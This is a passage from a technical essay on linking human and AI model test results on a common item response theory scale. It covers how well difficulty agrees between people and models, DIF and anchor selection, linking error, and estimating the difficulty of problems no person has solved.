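Other studies that calculate difficulty from AI models' answers have also found moderate or weak agreement. An early example is *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2019), which trained 1,000 small neural networks on different amounts of partly mislabelled data so that their ability would vary. It then fitted the Rasch model separately to the networks' answers and to existing answers from 1,000 crowd workers. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.41 for textual entailment and 0.33 for judging whether film reviews were positive. With a more complex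 type of network, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.39.

Noise in the human data can't explain those figures. When Lalor and colleagues split the crowd workers in half and estimated item difficulties from each half separately, the two sets of estimates correlated 0.99. One of the largest disagreements between people and networks was over a pair of sentences, one about two dogs playing in snow and the other about a cat sleeping on a floor, which the dataset labels a contradiction. It was the easiest item for the simpler networks and one of the hardest for people, many of whom thought both sentences could be true. The networks had probably learned the dataset's labelling convention, so this item is weak evidence of who understands the sentences better.

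Lalor and colleagues expected more sophisticated models to agree better with people. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, on four tests whose item difficulties were based on real students' answers. They fitted the Rasch model to the language models' right and wrong answers.

| Test | Items | Solved by at least 90% of models, all items | Same, hardest third for people | ρ with human difficulty |
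|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 667 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.30 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 0.39 |

The lower correlations show no sign of the improvement that Lalor and colleagues expected, but they don't show that newer models agree less with people either, because the tests differ from those of 2019. On the medical exam, the language models did almost as well on the questions hardest for people as on the rest. This is partly a ceiling effect, but that can't explain why the few questions that were hard for the models were so weakly related to those that were hard for medical students. On the other three tests, the items hardest for people were clearly harder for the models too.

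Agreement was somewhat higher in competition mathematics. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.52 between AI models' average accuracy on a problem and its difficulty rating from Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics education company. The correlation is negative because accuracy falls as difficulty rises. The ratings are human judgements, so this figure isn't directly comparable with correlations based on people's answers.

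AI models seem to agree with each other about difficulty more than they agree with humans. Kordi and colleagues estimated item difficulties from AI models, then checked them on Qwen3 models that they hadn't used for the estimates. The Qwen3 models' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin of items to the hardest. An order of difficulty can therefore be stable across AI models and still differ from the human order.

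The highest possible ρ is even lower with a single AI model. If the model answers a proportion $c$ of the items correctly, the items fall into only two tied groups, and ρ can be at most $\sqrt{3c(1-c)}$. For a model with 95% accuracy, that limit is 0.38, even if it fails exactly the items that people find hardest. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, compared 13 open-weight models, one at a time, with human difficulty on the US medical licensing exam and on PANCE, the licensing exam for physician assistants.

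The best correlation from right-or-wrong answers was 0.27 on each exam. On PANCE it came from Granite 3.3 8B, one of the smallest models tested. The probability a model assigned to the correct option gave higher correlations, 0.33 and 0.39. Probabilities can distinguish between items that a model answers correctly with different degrees of confidence, so they are a sensible choice when accuracy is close to 100%.

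### Difficulty that a model predicts for students

Many studies of "human-AI difficulty alignment" ask AI models to estimate how hard a question is for students, usually with the correct answer provided. An accurate estimate shows that the model can predict what students find hard, but not where the question belongs on a scale of the model's own ability.

Li and colleagues measured both the item difficulty that models predict and the difficulty calculated from the models' own answers. They report that the difficulty calculated from answers is even further from human difficulty than the predictions are, but their figures support this only for the models that predict better.

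| Test | ρ, models' own answers | ρ, average model's prediction | ρ, best model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

Although the averages are similar, the models' difficulty ratings are a poor guide to which questions the models themselves will fail. Li and colleagues also took pairs of questions, one that a model answered wrongly and one that it answered correctly, and checked which it had rated harder. On average, the models rated the missed question harder 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 did best, at 67%.

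How models are asked to judge difficulty also affects how well they agree with people. Xiong and colleagues asked models which of two items would be harder for examinees, then combined at least 40 such comparisons per item into one scale. The best model's scale correlated 0.42 with human difficulty on the medical licensing exam and 0.44 on PANCE, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 when the same model rated items one at a time. Claude Opus 5, a more capable commercial model, reached 0.44 and 0.49 when rating items one at a time. In the same study, models' right-or-wrong answers matched human difficulty less well, with a correlation of at most 0.27.

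Stronger models also tend to underestimate how hard questions are for students. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked GPT models to label reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. On a test set of 217 questions, GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 43% of the hard ones, GPT-5.4 labelled 5% and GPT-5 none. Yet GPT-5's labels had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the true ones, not far below GPT-4.1's 0.50, so it put the questions partly in the right order even though it underestimated their difficulty overall. Shifting all its ratings upwards could correct the underestimate but not the errors in the order.

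### Whether comparison has to wait for an invariance test

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues would object to putting people and AI models on one scale before anyone has tested whether it applies to both. Their July 2025 position paper, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explains that developers of a human test choose items to reflect a theory of some human trait and estimate the item values from a defined population. Any respondent, including a language model, can get a score on the finished test, but the score keeps its meaning only if measurement invariance holds. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers must test this condition before they compare groups. If it fails, either the test is flawed or the trait isn't the same in both groups. They recommend building new tests around traits that matter for AI models.

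One worked example comes from personality testing. A standard questionnaire asks whether respondents see themselves as inventive, an item meant to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the item's loading, which is its correlation with the trait, was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in their answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained only 6%.

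The 100 runs came from one model, which weakens this evidence. If the runs differed in open-mindedness a third as much as people do, the loading would fall from 0.60 to about 0.24 even if the item worked identically in both groups. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, but report that giving the model different personas, which creates more variety, didn't produce invariance either.

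The example also can't settle the question for ability tests, because personality items have no correct answers and it is unclear whether a language model has a personality to measure. When a person and a model both solve a mathematics problem, they have at least succeeded at the same task, since the correct answer is the same for both. But the example's logical point still applies to ability tests, because two groups can succeed at the same tasks for different reasons and find different tasks hard.

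*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues, to the contrary, that human and AI errors do correlate, "provided we find a good proxy of difficulty", though it grants that one could dismiss a common scale as wishful thinking. One example is the work of METR, which evaluates AI models and measures tasks by how long they take people. AI models succeed less often on longer tasks, and a logistic curve describes the decline well.

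The Spanish exams give this reply some support. When a configuration answered wrongly, it chose the wrong option that people chose most often 63.7% of the time. This is close to the 64.9% expected if it had picked among the wrong options in proportion to how often people chose them. The AI models therefore tended to choose much the same wrong answers as people, although they made far fewer mistakes.

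But the argument depends heavily on the proxy being good. If researchers call a proxy good because it predicts both human and AI errors, those errors will automatically correlate. They would need to choose the proxy on other grounds and then check it on new items. Human facility is the most obvious choice, but in the studies above it often predicts AI errors poorly.

The two sides may also be looking at different ranges of difficulty. Suppose an item's difficulty for AI models equals its difficulty for people plus a random disagreement with a standard deviation of $s$. If human difficulties have a standard deviation of σ, the correlation between the two is

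$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}.$$

With $s$ = 2 logits, the correlation is 0.45 on an exam where σ = 1 and 0.89 on a collection of tasks where σ = 4. The same amount of disagreement about each item can therefore produce a weak correlation across questions from one exam and a strong one across tasks that range from a few seconds to many hours. The strong correlation would justify saying that day-long tasks are generally harder than one-minute tasks for both groups, but not placing a single item precisely, because its position would still typically be off by 2 logits.

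Sühr and colleagues are right that an invariance test should come first, and a rank correlation can't replace one. García-Hidalgo and colleagues couldn't compare people and AI models of equal ability because they had only the percentage of candidates who chose each option. Researchers could make that comparison on the chemistry test and the university entrance exam, where DIF tests flagged between a quarter and three-quarters of the items. Those results come from only six chatbots, but they count against assuming that a whole ability test works the same way in both groups, even if some of its items do.

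## Choosing anchor items when any item may favour one group

Even if a whole test doesn't work the same way for people and AI models, some of its items may, and those could serve as anchors. Finding them is circular because a DIF test compares people and AI models of equal ability, but researchers need anchors before they can tell which people and models are equally able.

More data can't break the circle, as Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show with a short piece of algebra. Let δ be the AI models' advantage on an item, in log-odds, over equally able people. Now raise every AI model's ability by $c$, and lower the advantage on every item by $ac$, where $a$ is the item's discrimination. An AI model's log-odds of success become

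$$a(\theta+c-b)+(\delta-ac)=a(\theta-b)+\delta,$$

which is what they were before. An advantage of one logit on every Rasch anchor and one extra logit of ability are therefore two descriptions of the same responses. The difference matters only for other items. Higher ability should carry over to new problems, but an advantage that comes from having memorised the anchors won't.

### Ten items and three possible gaps

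Suppose researchers calibrate ten Rasch items separately on people and on AI models, setting mean ability to 0 in each group. The human difficulty minus the AI difficulty is 1.0 for items 1 to 7 and 3.0 for items 8 to 10. On a neutral item, this difference equals the gap in average ability between the groups, so the ten items can't all be neutral.

| Assumption | AI models' average lead | Items 1 to 7 | Items 8 to 10 |
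|---|---|---|---|
| DIF averages to zero (mean link) | 1.6 | 0.6 harder for AI models | 1.4 easier for AI models |
| Most items are neutral (median link) | 1.0 | neutral | 2.0 easier for AI models |
| Items 8 to 10 are neutral | 3.0 | 2.0 harder for AI models | neutral |

All three rows fit the responses equally well once each item can have its own difficulty in each group. For example, an item among the first seven with a human difficulty of 1.0 has a difficulty of 0 in the AI calibration, so the average AI model solves it half the time. The median link puts both the average AI model and the item's AI difficulty at 1.0, the mean link puts both at 1.6, and the last row puts both at 3.0, so the predicted success rate is 50% in each case.

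The median link needs separate difficulties for only three items, but preferring a link because it has few DIF items amounts to assuming that most items are neutral. Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, point out that the apparent difference in complexity disappears if items that shift together must shift by the same amount. The median link then needs one extra number, for items 8 to 10, and the last row also needs one, for items 1 to 7.

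In their invented school test, pupils at the end of primary school and at the start of secondary school answer three arithmetic questions. The difference in difficulty between two of the questions is the same in both groups, while the third question, 365 − 277, shifts relative to them. Researchers could anchor on the two that agree, because they are the majority, or on the subtraction, because it is the only question that both groups should find easy. Half of the secondary pupils pass with the first choice and about 10% with the second, although both choices give the same likelihood.

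### What the responses do determine

Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, conclude that DIF belongs to pairs of items, not to single items. Under the Rasch model, the distance between two items doesn't depend on where the scale has its zero, so researchers can compare it across groups without a link:

$$\Delta_{ij}=(b_i-b_j)_{\text{people}}-(b_i-b_j)_{\text{AI}}.$$

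Dividing the estimate of $\Delta_{ij}$ by its standard error gives a test statistic that is roughly normal in large samples. In the ten-item example, the difference in difficulty between two items is the same in both groups for 24 of the 45 pairs. For the other 21 pairs, which combine one of the first seven items with one of the last three, the difference changes by 2.0. Bechger and Maris call a set of items a cluster if the differences in difficulty between them are the same in both groups. Any cluster can serve as an anchor set, but the responses can't show which cluster favours neither group.

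This explains why an ordinary DIF test can give a different result for an item when other items are removed. Bechger and Maris used six items to compare Dutch trainee teachers who had entered from vocational education with those who had entered from secondary education, 2,768 people in all. Three standard tests flagged items 14, 16, 22 and 24. When Bechger and Maris removed items 14 and 16, the same tests no longer flagged items 22 and 24 but did flag item 3. The pair test suggests three clusters: item 3 alone, items 14 and 16, and items 20, 22 and 24. Removing one cluster changed the baseline against which the tests compared the remaining items.

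In another of their datasets, 424 twelve-year-olds took 15 reasoning items on a computer and 572 took them on paper. The items looked the same in both versions, yet they seemed to fall into clusters of seven, five and three, so no cluster contained a majority. Bechger and Maris identified the clusters by eye, and the children were convenience samples, so the exact grouping is uncertain. Still, if moving from paper to screen can split the items this way among children, it is risky to assume that most items favour neither group when one group consists of AI models.

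The pair test also needs large samples. In Bechger and Maris's simulations, samples of fewer than 500 test-takers per group were too small to detect even moderate differences, and few studies include 500 distinct AI models. The two-parameter model leaves the scale's unit undetermined as well as its origin, so only ratios of distances between items are comparable across groups, and researchers need at least three items to detect any DIF in difficulty.

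### Removing items until the rest agree

Purification, the most common remedy, starts with every item as an anchor. Researchers test each item, drop the ones they flag, compute a new link and repeat until the anchor set stops changing. In the ten-item example, the first link is the mean, 1.6. Dropping items more than 1 logit from that link removes items 8 to 10, and the link settles at 1.0.

The outcome of purification depends on which items dominate the first average. If four items had a difference of 1.0 and six had 3.0, the first link would be 2.2. The four items would be 1.2 logits away and the six only 0.8, so purification would drop the four and settle at 3.0. That link is correct if the six items are neutral, but 2 logits too high if the four are. *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2022) reports that purification no longer keeps false flags at the intended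 rate once about a quarter or more of the items favour the same group. Wallin and Huang add that a stable anchor set does not prove that its items are neutral.

Partial invariance keeps suspect items in the fit but gives them separate values for each group, so only the items with shared values link the groups. PISA, the international assessment of 15-year-olds, has moved towards this approach. Robitzsch (2024), in *Bias and Linking Error in Fixed Item Parameter Calibration*, explains that older rounds in effect used the same fixed item values for every country. More recent rounds give an item its own values in a country where its DIF is especially large, which in effect excludes the item from comparisons with that country.

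This approach assumes that the items with shared values are neutral and that the excluded items aren't essential to the comparison. The second assumption can fail when comparing people with AI models. If AI models are unusually good at long calculations, giving those items separate values for each group removes that strength from the measured gap. Removing it is correct only if long calculations aren't part of the ability the test is meant to measure, which no DIF statistic can determine.

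### Letting most items decide

The median link uses the gap that minimises the sum of the absolute DIF effects. In the ten-item example, that sum is 6.0 for the median link, 8.4 for the mean link and 14.0 if items 8 to 10 are assumed to be neutral. When discriminations differ, a weighted median minimises the sum. The median link is right if the typical item is neutral, and the mean link is right if items that favour people cancel those that favour AI models. Wallin and Huang stress that the responses alone justify neither assumption.

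Robust scaling is a more refined version of the median link. Halpin (2024), in the published version of the 2022 preprint, treats items with DIF as outliers. In the Rasch case, each item $i$ gives its own estimate $Y_i$ of the gap between the groups. The procedure starts near the median of these estimates and then takes a weighted average, in which an item's weight is its precision multiplied by

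$$\left[1-\left(\frac{Y_i-\hat\mu}{k_i}\right)^2\right]^2.$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the current estimate of the gap. An item further than $k_i$ from $\hat\mu$ gets a weight of zero. Halpin sets $k_i$ at about 1.96 standard errors, so that the procedure would wrongly drop about 5% of neutral items. The procedure then recalculates the average and the weights until they stop changing.

In the ten-item example, items 8 to 10 are 2.0 logits from the median. If $k_i$ is about 0.6, they get no weight, so the link is 1.0. But a search that started at 3.0 would stay there, because items 1 to 7 would get no weight. Halpin recommends plotting the function that the procedure minimises. If the function has several minima of similar depth, one option is to report each solution and consider what it would mean in practice.

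Halpin tested the method on simulated responses to 16 items from 500 people per group, with DIF of 0.5 always in the same direction. False flags stayed at an acceptable rate until 7 of the 16 items had DIF, while the comparison methods got steadily worse as more items had DIF. No method of this kind can be expected to work when half or more of the items are equally biased in one direction. At exactly half, the neutral and biased items can be swapped without changing the fit, so counting items can't identify the neutral set. Above half, the larger set is the wrong one to use as anchors.

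DIF is less harmful when it runs in both directions. Halpin applied the method to ten questions about early learning that caregivers had answered for 412 four-year-olds in Fiji and 978 in Vietnam. Six items, more than half, had DIF in their overall level, but some favoured one country and some the other, and the procedure had one clear solution. Three items showed no DIF of any kind. A purified likelihood-ratio test that checked difficulty and discrimination together flagged all ten, which would leave no anchors.

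Halpin considers robust scaling most suitable for at least 350 respondents per group. Researchers can also use it more simply, to check the ordinary link. In *Differential test functioning via robust scaling*, Halpin (2024) proposes comparing the group difference estimated from all items with an estimate that gives less weight to items with DIF. In the ten-item example, the two estimates are 1.6 and 1.0 logits, so 0.6 logits of the apparent lead depends on how researchers treat three items. If the estimates are close, a few odd items are probably not distorting the link, but all the items could still favour the same group. Halpin's *robustDIF* package (2026) can test both single items and the whole test.

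### When the neutral items may be a minority

Most items may well be neutral for two groups of students who follow the same curriculum, but when the groups are people and AI models, a single cause of DIF can affect most of a test.

Memorisation is the clearest case of most items favouring one group. Suppose AI models' true lead over people is 1.0 logit, but seven of ten questions come from a public exam in their training data, which makes those questions 2.0 logits easier for them. The models then appear to lead by 3.0 logits on those seven questions and by 1.0 on the other three. The median link and robust scaling both give a lead of 3.0, which makes the three unseen questions look unfairly hard for AI models. Researchers who purified the anchors would remove those three questions, even though they are the only ones that measure the lead correctly.

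Image items can cause the opposite error. If AI models misread diagrams and most questions contain one, the median link understates the models' ability, and the text-only questions seem to favour them. If only a few questions contain diagrams, robust scaling should work well. The share of affected items therefore matters as much as the size of the effect. Researchers can often count the questions with images, even when they can't tell which questions a model has memorised.

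The chemistry results from Zeinfeld and colleagues show that estimates of the gap between chatbots and students can vary far more across real items than in the ten-item example. Subtracting the students' log-odds of success on an item from the chatbots' gives a rough estimate of the gap. Across the ten items that logistic regression flagged, these estimates range from −2.7 to 3.9, with a mean of −0.2 and a median of −1.4. These ten would be a poor set of anchors on their own, since the DIF test flagged them as favouring one group. But treating the remaining 12 as neutral would rely on a matching score computed from the same chemistry test.

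### Using evidence from outside the responses

Researchers can choose anchors by content before they look at any results. For people and AI models, good candidates are newly written questions without images that give both groups the same information and answer format. This approach can work even if most items favour one group or the other, but someone must be able to tell which items are neutral. However, Maeda and Lu noted that expert reviews of flagged items are often inconclusive even for human groups, which people understand much better than they understand AI models.

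Experiments could give better evidence than judgement alone. Researchers could rewrite each anchor with new names and numbers, then give both versions to comparable samples of people and to the AI models. Suppose the new versions of items 8 to 10 are 2.0 logits harder for AI models but no harder for people, while items 1 to 7 don't change for either group. Memorisation would then explain the disagreement, and a lead of 1.0 logits would be much more credible than one of 3.0. Researchers could test the effect of images in the same way, by replacing a diagram with a full description.

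Rewriting an item can't remove an advantage that comes from practice with a whole type of problem. That may be acceptable, because the advantage carries over to new problems of the same type and can reasonably count as part of ability. But the advantage would still mislead anyone who used those anchors to compare people and AI models on a different type of problem.

### Linking error and bias from random DIF

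Even if DIF favours neither group on average across all possible questions, its effects won't cancel exactly across the anchors on a given test. Another set of anchors would give a slightly different gap in average ability between the groups. This uncertainty is called linking error, and testing more people or more AI models doesn't reduce it. If the DIF effects have a standard deviation of $\tau$ logits and there are $I$ similar anchors, the linking error in the gap is roughly $\tau/\sqrt{I}$.

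Robitzsch derived the linking error for fixed-parameter calibration and also found a bias. He treated the estimated mean and standard deviation of ability as functions of the DIF effects and expanded them around the case without DIF. The first-order terms average to zero because the DIF effects do. The squared DIF effects average to their variance, τ², which leaves a bias proportional to τ². Adding anchors reduces the linking error but not this bias.

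He confirmed the result in a simulation with 15 two-parameter items, a true mean of 0.3 and a true standard deviation of 1.2. The figures below are for an unlimited number of test-takers, so all the error comes from DIF.

| Standard deviation of DIF, τ | Bias in mean ability | Bias in SD of ability | Typical error in mean ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.002 | −0.005 | 0.054 |
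| 0.4 | −0.010 | −0.018 | 0.108 |
| 0.6 | −0.022 | −0.041 | 0.161 |

With 250 test-takers and τ = 0.6, the typical error in the mean was 0.182, only slightly more than the 0.161 with unlimited test-takers. Robitzsch attributes the bias to misfit. Random DIF makes items look less discriminating than their frozen values imply, and the calibration compensates by underestimating the spread of ability.

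These biases are small, but τ may be much larger between people and AI models. If the bias kept growing with τ², it would reach about −0.14 in the mean and −0.26 in the standard deviation at τ = 1.5. The approximation may not hold for τ that large, so these figures are only a warning. They also apply only to DIF that averages to zero, not to anchors that favour one group overall.

Haebara's method and the Stocking-Lord method have a similar bias under random DIF. Robitzsch therefore prefers a variant of mean/mean linking that uses the geometric mean of the discriminations, except in very small samples, which are common with AI models. These two curve methods did better in the simulations by Weber and colleagues, where badly estimated items were the main problem. With few AI models, badly estimated items may still cause more error than random DIF.

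Researchers can estimate linking error from real data with an item jackknife, which repeats the analysis leaving out one anchor at a time. In the ten-item example, the mean link varies between 1.44 and 1.67, which implies a standard error of 0.31. The median link stays at 1.0 whichever item is left out, so its jackknife standard error is zero. That zero shouldn't be taken as certainty, because dropping one item can't overturn a majority of seven to three. Linking error measures how much the link would vary by chance if the anchors were redrawn from a pool of similar items. If the pool contains only public exam questions, adding more of them makes the estimate look more precise but doesn't remove any effect of memorisation.

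### Anchor-corrected shifts between languages

The November 2026 study *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used anchor items to compare languages, rather than people with AI models. Just over 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, answered each benchmark in English and in translation. The researchers fitted the Rasch model separately in each language, then linked each language to English using the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. The DIF rates given earlier, 48.3% of the tested items on MGSM and 31.8% on MMLU, were measured after this correction.

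On MGSM, which has 250 items in each language, the standard deviation of an item's rank across languages ranged from about 3 places to 92. Choosing anchors by rank stability is a sensible way to find items that move little relative to the others but, like other methods based only on responses, it can't detect a shift shared by every anchor. It may also favour very easy and very hard items, which tend to stay at the ends of the ranking even when their difficulties in logits are poorly estimated.

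This way of choosing anchors would be harder to apply to people and AI models. The researchers had 11 languages on MGSM and seven on MMLU, so they could see which items kept their rank across many comparisons. People and AI models provide only one comparison. One could divide people by country and AI models by developer, but an item that is stable across countries and across developers may still shift between people and AI models.

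The study tested only difficulty, because discriminations varied too much between languages to provide a stable set of anchors. If they vary as much between people and AI models, researchers will struggle to estimate the link constant $A$ as well as $B$.

### Reporting results under several anchor sets

The choice of a single anchor item can greatly change which items appear to have DIF. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compares two groups of students who took a 13-item exam in back-to-back sessions. With item 1 as the anchor, every other item except item 9 seems to differ in difficulty between the groups. With another anchor, only items 1, 7 and 9 seem to differ.

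Researchers could report the gap between people and AI models as estimated from all the anchors, from robust scaling, from text-only questions and from newly written questions. They should choose these sets before seeing the results and make each one large enough to give a usable estimate. If the estimates agree, memorisation and images are unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the sets differ in those respects, but one group could still have an advantage that is present in every set.

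If the gaps disagree, averaging them would hide the disagreement. Bechger and colleagues suggest treating clusters as measures of different abilities and reporting the group difference on each. In the ten-item example, researchers would report that AI models lead by 1.0 logit on items 1 to 7 and by 3.0 on items 8 to 10, without having to decide which items are neutral. Anyone who needs a single scale would have to allow for any gap from 1.0 to 3.0 logits. A problem that only AI models have attempted, with a difficulty of 2.0 on the AI scale, could then be anywhere from 3.0 to 5.0 on the human scale.

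## How the linked scale gives a difficulty to items no person solves

An item that every person fails has no finite difficulty on a scale built from human answers. But if AI models sometimes solve it, it has a difficulty on their scale, and the link constants $A$ and $B$ convert that difficulty to human units. The converted value should not fall below the minimum set by the human failures.

### What 200 failures show

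Suppose 200 people, all at θ = 0, try an item and all fail. If each has a probability $p$ of success, all 200 fail with probability $(1-p)^{200}$. That falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds 1.49%, so 1.49% is the 95% upper bound on their success rate. Under the Rasch model, the bound on difficulty is

$$b \ge \log\frac{1-0.0149}{0.0149}\approx 4.2.$$

When everyone fails an item, the results put a lower bound on its difficulty but no upper bound. The lower bound rises by 2.3 logits for each tenfold increase in the number of people tested, to 6.5 with 2,000 people and 8.8 with 20,000. Under the two-parameter model, the lower bound with 200 people is $4.2/a$, which is 2.1 for a steep item with $a$ = 2 and 8.4 for a shallow one with $a$ = 0.5, and $a$ can't be estimated from failures alone.

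Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem and often approximate the bound on $p$ by $3/n$, the Rule of Three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, compare that rule with Bayesian estimates and warn that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting estimates. Here, a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 0.50%, which corresponds to a difficulty of 5.3. The Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, gives 0.25% and 6.0 from the same data. Winkler and colleagues prefer priors that contain outside information, which AI models' answers to the same item could provide.

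Human answers also can't show which of two items is harder if everyone fails both. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulates the same problem for examinees, using a test that is too easy. When a quarter of the examinees had perfect scores, the top fifth had about 43 distinct ability estimates, down from 369 when perfect scores were rare. A scale of a different shape gave the same count, because no item response model can separate examinees with identical answers.

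### Converting a difficulty from the AI scale

In the earlier example with five anchors, $A$ was 1.25 and $B$ was 1.875. Suppose an AI model at 2.4 on the AI scale solves the item in half of its attempts, so the item's difficulty there is 2.4. On the human scale it is

$$1.25 \times 2.4 + 1.875 = 4.875.$$

If the item's discrimination is 1.25 on the AI scale, it becomes 1 on the human scale, and an average person's predicted chance of success is about 0.8%. Among 200 such people, the expected number of successes is 1.5, and all 200 would fail about 22% of the time, so the 200 failures are compatible with the link.

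The 200 failures wouldn't be compatible with every link. If the item's discrimination were 1 on the AI scale, it would convert to 0.8, and the average person would have a 2.0% chance of solving the item. The chance that all 200 people fail would then be less than 2%, so their failures would be a reason to doubt the link or the shape of the curve. Human failures can count against a link that makes an item too easy for people, but not against one that makes it too hard. A link that put the same item's difficulty at 10 or 20 would pass this check.

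The conversion needs at least one AI model that sometimes solves the item. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, points out that IRT can't predict the difficulty of an item nobody has solved, and proposes a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's answers. The items are sequences to continue, such as a list of countries in a particular order. An item's difficulty has two parts, both in bits. The first is how improbable the shortest prompt that produces the right continuation is under a reference language model, and the second is the logarithm of the number of tokens the model then needs. Across twelve AI models, success had a rank correlation of −0.79 with this measure. But the method builds each item from a known rule, so it can't be applied to an open mathematics problem, whose answer nobody knows.

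### How the error grows with distance

If $A$ changes while the anchors' means still match, each item's converted difficulty moves in proportion to its distance from the average anchor difficulty, which is −1.5 on the AI scale. The outermost anchors are 0.8 from that point, and the unsolved item is 3.9 from it. If $A$ were 1.35 instead of 1.25, the outermost anchors would move by only 0.08, so a plot of the anchors would look almost as good as before, but the unsolved item would move by 0.39, to about 5.27.

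The average person's predicted chance of solving the item doesn't change, because the item's discrimination falls as its difficulty rises, and the two effects cancel exactly at average ability. For a person at θ = 3, the chance drops from 13% to 11%. Errors in $A$ therefore distort predictions for experts, the people most likely to try such a problem.

DIF in the anchors is one source of these errors. Suppose each anchor strays from the true line by a random amount with a standard deviation of $s$. For an item at $x$ on the AI scale, the resulting error in human units is roughly

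$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{I}+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}},$$

where the $x_i$ are the AI difficulties of the $I$ anchors and $\bar x$ is their mean. With $s$ = 0.5 and the unsolved item at 2.4, this gives:

| Number of anchors | SD of their AI difficulties | Error at the average anchor | Error at the unsolved item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 1.56 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
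| 30 | 1.13 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

Doubling the spread of the anchors' difficulties improves the difficulty estimate for a distant item about as much as using four times as many anchors. But widening the spread by adding harder anchors requires finding items that are hard for AI models and that some people still solve.

A single bad anchor at the hard end can cause a larger error than random noise. Suppose the AI models have memorised the hardest of the five anchors, which lowers its AI difficulty from −0.7 to −1.2. Mean/sigma linking then gives $A$ = 1.58 and $B$ = 2.53, and the unsolved item's difficulty rises from 4.9 to 6.3. The human failures can't be used to detect this error, because they are also consistent with a harder item.

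*IRT Linking and Gradient Asymmetry* describes a simulation in which three linking methods agreed with each other but not with the true values. For the slightly more able AI group, the methods' constants would convert an AI difficulty of 4 to between 3.36 and 3.53, whereas the true abilities imply 3.8.

Few AI models can solve such an item, which adds sampling error. If six independent models each make one attempt with an even chance of success, this error is 0.82 in human units. Combined with the 0.64 from 30 narrowly spread anchors, the total error is about 1.0, so a 95% range for the item's difficulty would run from 2.8 to 6.9. The 200 human failures make values below 4.2 implausible, which removes much of the lower half of that range. More attempts by the same six models would reduce the 0.82, but the error from differences between models would remain.

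### A chain through weaker models

All these calculations assume that people and the AI models that solve the item can share anchors, which is unrealistic if the models are very far ahead. If the best models are 8 logits above the average person, even a Rasch item halfway between them is one that the average person solves only 1.8% of the time and the best models fail only 1.8% of the time, so each answer carries little information.

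A weaker model, such as an older or smaller one, can link people to the strongest models. It makes enough mistakes on ordinary items to share anchors with people and solves enough hard items to share anchors with the strongest models. If it is 4 logits above the average person and 4 below the strongest models, the items halfway along each link have success rates of 12% for the weaker side and 88% for the stronger. Each answer then gives about six times as much information as in a direct link, which more than makes up for needing two links instead of one.

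The part of such a chain that links AI models to one another already exists in another form. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Two AI models needn't have taken the same benchmark, as long as other results connect them. The estimated capabilities rise linearly over time, though the method uses no dates. This scale places whole benchmarks rather than single items, and adding people to it would still require items that they and the weaker models both attempt.

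To combine two links, one converts twice. If $A_1$ and $B_1$ convert the weaker models' scale to the human one, and $A_2$ and $B_2$ convert the stronger models' scale to the weaker models' one, the whole chain has

$$A=A_1A_2,\qquad B=A_1B_2+B_1.$$

With $A_1$ = 1.25 and $B_1$ = 1.875 as before, and invented values of $A_2$ = 1.1 and $B_2$ = 2, a problem with difficulty 1.0 on the stronger models' scale has difficulty 3.1 on the weaker models' scale and 5.75 on the human scale. An error of 0.1 in $A_1$ now changes the human-scale difficulty by 0.46, because the problem is even further from the human anchors. An error of 0.3 in $B_2$ changes it by 0.375, because the error is multiplied by $A_1$.

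Exam boards know this problem because each new version of a test inherits the errors of earlier links. Guo (2010), in *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings*, found that the error accumulated over many links can be large enough to matter relative to a score's ordinary measurement error. *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift* followed conversions across 44 administrations of the SAT, the American college admission test. Conversions that used a single link at each step drifted, and the study treats using several links as a way to slow the drift. Battauz (2011), in *IRT Methods for Chain and Multiple Equating*, derived standard errors for indirect links and an efficient way to average the constants from different paths between the same two tests.

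Biases in the same direction add up along a chain of links, while independent errors partly cancel. Over four links, a random error of 0.3 in each gives a total error of about 0.6, but a shared bias of 0.3 gives 1.2. Shared biases are a real risk with AI models because each generation may have seen more of the old test questions than the one before. If so, every link through those questions will overstate the newer generation's lead, and the estimated difficulty for people of the open problem at the end of the chain will be too high.

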